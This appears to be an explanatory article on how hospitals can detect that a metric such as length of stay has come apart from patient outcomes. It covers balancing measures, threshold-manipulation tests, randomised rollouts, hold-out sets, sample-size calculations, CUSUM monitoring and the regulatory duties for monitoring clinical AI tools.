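A proxy can pass all of these tests and still fail once people start aiming for it, because earlier data can't show how their efforts will change it. Suppose an insurer audits coded severity and finds that it agrees closely with blood tests in every group of patients. The insurer then starts paying hospitals more for sicker patients, and they begin to record extra diagnoses. The audit was accurate for the earlier records, but doctors wrote those when they had less to gain from adding diagnoses.

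More old records would only give a more precise estimate of the past relationship between the proxy and patients' outcomes. Hsiao and Parast make a similar point about drug trials, where a surrogate's success in a completed study matters less than whether it will work in the next one. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring patients' outcomes after it starts using the tool.

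## How can a hospital tell that a metric in use has come apart from its outcome?

Once a tool or target is in use, the easiest check is to track a second measure that should get worse if the first improves in a way that harms patients. The most reliable check is to use the tool for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients treated without it, but this requires many patients and raises ethical questions.

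### A second number beside the first

A balancing measure is a second measure that a hospital tracks to detect harm caused by improving the first. For length of stay, sensible choices are deaths within 30 days of admission and every return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, including emergency visits and observation stays. In the Milwaukee records that Pyakuryal and colleagues examined, the official readmission measure missed 24% of returns after bypass surgery and 30% after heart attacks.

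*Association of Pathways to Success Launch With Quality* (Ying, Shay and colleagues, 2025) studied accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings when their Medicare patients cost less than expected. In July 2019 Medicare began moving these groups to contracts under which they also pay part of any losses. The paper tracked readmissions, which the programme targeted, and used observation stays, which were not a target, as a balancing measure. If the groups had been hiding readmissions by recording returning patients as observation stays, readmissions would have fallen and observation stays would have risen. Instead, readmissions rose by 0.61 percentage points relative to other Medicare patients, and observation stays did not change significantly.

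The results for a second pair, heart-failure admissions and emergency visits for heart failure, were less conclusive. Neither changed significantly, but the estimate for visits was too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 15%. The study also covered only the first nine months of the new contracts and did not count deaths.

Hospitals can game a pair of measures as well as a single one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients who stay five days on average, of whom 150 return within 30 days and 50 die. It then starts admitting 200 people with mild illness whom it would previously have sent home from the emergency department. They stay one day each, ten return and none die. The average stay falls to 4.3 days, the return rate from 15% to 13.3% and the death rate from 5% to 4.2%, although nothing has changed for the original 1,000. Tracking a group that the hospital can't choose, such as everyone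 who arrives at the emergency department with pneumonia, would help. Adding more balancing measures wouldn't, because the extra patients improve every rate at once.

Manheim suggests keeping the choice of metric secret, choosing the metric at random, or choosing it after the event. A health ministry could announce in January that it will check one of ten balancing measures, then pick one at random in December. Hospitals would have less reason to concentrate on any one of them. But they may think it unfair to be judged on a measure they didn't know about, and secrecy can undermine trust.

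### Too many patients just inside the limit

When a target has a sharp limit, the records may show how staff responded to it. Tenbensel and colleagues measured the pile-up of patients just before New Zealand's six-hour limit with a simple formula:

$$\text{spike} = a - \frac{b+c}{2}$$

Here $a$ is the percentage of admitted patients who left the emergency department in the last 15 minutes before the limit, and $b$ and $c$ are the percentages for the 15-minute periods just before and after. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 9%, 4% and 2%, the spike is 6 percentage points. In 2009 three of the four hospitals had no visible spike. By 2012 three had spikes of around 4 points, and the fourth had one of more than 8.

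The economist Justin McCrary proposed a related check, the density test, in 2008. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) explains it with exam marks. A teacher may raise a mark just below the pass line but has no reason to change one just above it, so marks become scarce just below the line and pile up just above it. Nobody's illness changes at exactly four hours, so without a target, about as many patients should leave in the five minutes before four hours as in the five minutes after.

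*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a version that needs only the counts on each side. Suppose 180 patients leave in the five minutes before the limit and 120 in the five minutes after. If each of the 300 was equally likely to fall on either side, we'd expect 150 before the limit, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{300 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 8.7.$$

The actual count is 3.5 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

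The next step is to estimate how many patients left early because of the limit, as Gruber and colleagues did for England with a fitted curve. They chose the curve's upper cut-off so that the shortfall of patients after the limit matched the excess before it. The patients who moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes sooner on average. Gruber and colleagues also used the last digits of the recorded times to estimate that staff had entered false times for fewer than 1% of patients.

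Their comparison of deaths assumed that the patients doctors had hurried were typical, and they tested this by looking for an effect of the target on patients' age. A target cannot change a patient's age, so an apparent effect would have shown that the hurried patients were an unusual group. They found no such effect.

The density test can miss manipulation when a hospital moves cases across the threshold in both directions. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) shows that a smooth count is evidence against manipulation only under extra conditions, for example that people move cases in one direction only. Under Medicare's two-midnight rule, a hospital might keep 30 patients past the second midnight so that they qualify as inpatients, and discharge 30 others early, just before that midnight, to free beds. The counts on each side would look normal.

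These tests also don't work when the target is an average, because no individual patient is just inside or outside it. A hospital told to cut its mean stay from six days to five could discharge everyone slightly too early without creating a spike. The readmission measure does have a sharp 30-day limit, so an auditor could look for extra admissions on day 31.

### Records the hospital doesn't control

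In New Zealand, the staff who had to meet the target also recorded when patients arrived and left, and nobody outside the hospitals audited the times. Tenbensel and colleagues consider gaming inevitable under that arrangement and recommend independent verification. Hamblin and Shuker reply that verification means paying to collect data about data, and that heavier reporting can deepen the mistrust that led to gaming. They prefer that hospitals and government agree on local measures. Agreeing on measures may reduce the motive to game, but someone still has to check whether gaming has decreased.

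A death register is the hardest of these records for a hospital to influence, and it includes patients who die at home. But it doesn't explain why they died, so hospitals usually use chart review to find out, with clinicians reading a patient's full record. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes chart review as a common standard for judging what caused an injury or a readmission.

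*Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* describes a surgical department that had set up a team to respond to deteriorating patients. Reviewers read the records of patients who had died on its wards between 2010 and 2019. The share whose care included an omission, such as a failure to monitor vital signs or a late transfer to intensive care, fell from 40% to 20%, then 11%, across three periods. This share reflects the quality of care more directly than a count of calls to the team would. But the review included only patients who died on the wards, so the same method would miss anyone who went home too early and died there. Reviewers also depend on what staff wrote down.

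Patients can report things that no record contains, such as whether they could manage the stairs. But the sickest patients are the least likely to answer the phone, so a hospital needs to find out what happened to those who don't reply. Appeals against an insurer's denials are another outside check, but the inspector general's figures cover only the 18% that patients challenged.

Incident reports are a poor substitute for these records. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a length-of-stay model in use at a hospital and calls its operation safe partly because there were no patient-harm incidents. A person checked every prediction before it could affect care, which is a safeguard. But if a patient dies at home ten days after discharge, nobody is likely to file a report attributing the death to a prediction. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in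 Health* (2026) warns that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

Newer monitoring methods use software to read more records than people could. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes one for programs that interpret medical scans. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's report and compares it with the program's prediction, and local experts examine the disagreements. But if the radiologist saw the prediction before writing the report, the two may agree because the report repeats the program's mistake.

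Some hospitals also use one AI system to judge another's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review new cases, including ones the judge accepted, because the judge's scoring rules may overlook harm. Re-scoring the same old cases would show whether the judge had changed, but not whether it still works for current patients.

Even an elaborate monitoring system can leave out patients' outcomes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an assistant built into hospital records, whose developers tracked scores on a quality checklist, users' comments, technical performance and cost. Over three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. This is good evidence that clinicians were happier with the assistant, but all four measures are proxies, and clinicians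 can be happy with a tool that doesn't help patients.

### Comparing patients with and without the tool

The methods described so far can raise suspicion that a metric has failed. To find out whether a tool caused the change, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

The simplest way is to compare patient outcomes before and after the system's launch. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) studied software that alerted a response team to abnormal vital signs on two wards in a British hospital. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study had no comparison group, so the alerts or any other difference between the two periods could have caused the fall.

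An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after the launch, so it can account for an existing trend:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3\,(t-T)\,A_t$$

$Y_t$ is the death rate in month $t$, and $A_t$ is 0 before the launch in month $T$ and 1 from then on. $\beta_1$ is the trend before launch, $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump at launch, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the trend. Suppose the death rate had been falling by 0.02 percentage points a month for two years, from about 5.5% to 5.0%, and then stayed at 5.0% after launch. Comparing the averages before and after launch would show an improvement of about a quarter of a percentage point, but the time series would show that the death rate had stopped falling. Khera and colleagues used the same logic to test whether the trend in deaths changed with the readmission penalty. The method can't separate the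 tool's effect from that of a new staffing rota that began in the same month.

Comparison hospitals help to separate a tool's effect from changes that affect every hospital, but hospitals that volunteer for new software may differ from the rest. A hospital group can avoid this problem by introducing the tool in stages and choosing the order at random, so that each hospital serves as a comparison until it gets the tool. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* describes such a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Staff recognised the condition more often and patients' stays got shorter, but deaths within 30 days did not fall. A hospital that tracked only length of stay might have assumed that survival had improved too.

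Study design can also affect how beneficial kidney alerts appear. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better results for patients, such as fewer deaths or faster recovery. Three randomised trials suggested that the alerts helped less and might do harm in some settings.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reported one of those trials in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. Its data record, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), lists 6,030 adults at six hospitals. The alert software randomly chose whether to show an alert for each patient. The NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others.

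Physician's Weekly reported that doctors responded to the alerts by ordering more tests and recording acute kidney injury more often. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. The gap is alarming, but it comes from a small part of a trial that found no overall effect, so other trials need to replicate it before anyone treats it as established. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although the condition progressed less often.

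Randomising individual patients can lead a trial to underestimate the effect of alerts. A doctor who sees an alert for one patient may start checking the kidneys of the next, who is in the group without alerts, which makes the care of the two groups more similar. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but requires more patients.

Studies with weaker designs continue to produce encouraging results. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, October 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues, in which software that calls the response team automatically was associated with fewer deaths in hospital. The record of kidney alerts is a reason to wait for a randomised trial before crediting the software.

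### When a good alert looks wrong

A successful alert can seem to overestimate risk, as when heart-attack predictions lead doctors to prescribe effective drugs, and retraining can then undo its benefit. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of readmission, but only 15% return because nurses visit them at home. If the hospital retrains the model on those results, the new version will predict 15%, the nurses will stop visiting, and 30% of similar patients will return.

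Looking only at patients whom nobody visited doesn't solve this. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* that untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks. The high-risk patients whom staff chose not to treat may be unusual in ways that nobody recorded. Past alerts are also a poor guide because a real alert would have changed everything recorded after it, as *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains.

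A hospital can avoid the problem by hiding the scores of a random share of patients, known as a hold-out set. For example, a hospital might have 2,000 patients with a predicted 30% risk of returning. It hides the scores of 200 of them, and 15% of the other 1,800 return.

| Patients who return, score hidden | Patients who return, score shown | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | The model is accurate, and acting on it helps |
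| 15% | 15% | The model overestimates the risk, and acting on it does nothing |
| 10% | 15% | The model overestimates the risk, and acting on it does harm |

The patients whose scores were shown look the same in all three cases, so a hospital needs the hidden scores to tell a tool that halves readmissions from one that increases them.

The objection to a hold-out set is that the hospital withholds information that could help a patient, usually without asking her. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take this seriously in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, but reply that patients in the hold-out set can still have every treatment and their doctors can still judge the risk themselves. Without a hold-out set, the scores may become less accurate for everyone. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers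 differ from other patients, so the retrained model could be worse for people who rarely volunteer.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether it is acceptable to hide a risk score for some patients (a hold-out set) depends on what the score predicts. SPARRA, used in Scotland, estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year, and family doctors treat it as one consideration among many, so hiding it for a while is unlikely to do much harm. Epic's sepsis model warns about patients who may need treatment within minutes, and the researchers say that a hold-out set there would grossly violate research ethics. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) accepts that a hospital that refuses to use a hold-out set will have a less accurate score.

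That argument assumes that the score helps patients. For many tools nobody knows whether it does, so withholding the score doesn't clearly deprive patients of a benefit. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial, patients without alerts were less likely to die than patients with them. The case for withholding a score is strongest when the tool is new, before staff rely on it and while its benefit is still in doubt.

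### How long before the harm shows

A hospital can usually confirm that stays have become shorter long before it could detect an increase in deaths. To compare two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for an average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the change to detect, and

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

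for a rate that changes from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The constants set the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%, which means that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. The table uses the 0.67-day reduction reported in Connecticut, with an assumed standard deviation of five days. The last column assumes that each group has 10,000 discharges a year.

| Change to detect | Patients per group | Time needed |
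|---|---|---|
| Mean stay falls by 0.67 days | 870 | 1 month |
| Returns within 30 days rise from 15.0% to 16.5% | 9,300 | 11 months |
| Deaths rise from 5.0% to 5.5% | 31,000 | 3 years |

That rise in deaths would mean 50 more a year among 10,000 patients. A study with 870 patients per group would have only about a 7% chance of detecting it. Even if the study found identical death rates, it couldn't rule out an increase from 5% to 7%. So when a study was just large enough to measure a fall in stays, its finding that deaths "did not change significantly" is almost no reassurance. The kidney trial had 6,030 patients, less than a tenth of the 62,000 needed in total. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar results, so a study that compares wards needs more patients than the table lists.

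Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their data or by tracking more common problems, such as returns. They can also check continuously instead of waiting for a fixed date. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of excess deaths:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + O_t - E_t - k)$$

Each week the hospital adds the observed deaths $O_t$ to a running total, then subtracts the expected deaths $E_t$ and a small allowance $k$ for chance. With 5 expected deaths a week and $k$ set at 0.5, a 30% rise to 6.5 deaths a week makes the total grow by about one a week, so it passes a limit of 8 in roughly two months. The 10% rise in the table would take much longer to detect. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

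Feng and colleagues adapted this method to models whose predictions change care. In their simulations, clinicians' excessive trust in a model could delay detection of its deterioration. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that a hospital wants to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as estimate accuracy precisely. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for a change in the patients and a decline in the model's performance. Neither test would detect the problem if a model kept predicting discharges accurately while patients left too early.

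### Who has to look

The legal duties fall mainly on manufacturers and cover only some of the software hospitals use. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and hospitals must also report such deaths. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for hospital administration and some decision support whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. A length-of-stay forecast used to plan beds may therefore fall outside the rules. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

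In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for each device and to report serious incidents within 15 days. In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 also requires organisations that deploy health software to manage its risks while they use it.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

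Most of these duties depend on somebody noticing a fault or connecting an injury with the software. None specifically requires a hospital to check whether shorter stays still mean prompt recovery. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* assigns developers to track the model's stability and hospitals to track safety in use. It also warns that data held by separate organisations can hinder this monitoring. A developer rarely learns what happened to a patient after discharge, and the hospital may not know either if the patient sought help elsewhere.

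Hospitals may also lose interest once the metric looks good. Sperber and colleagues simulated the use of Duke's readmission score and found that interest in the tool faded as the readmission rate approached Medicare's goal. If interest in checking for harm fades the same way, a hospital will stop checking after it has removed most of the easy delays, when further gains in the metric are more likely to harm patients.
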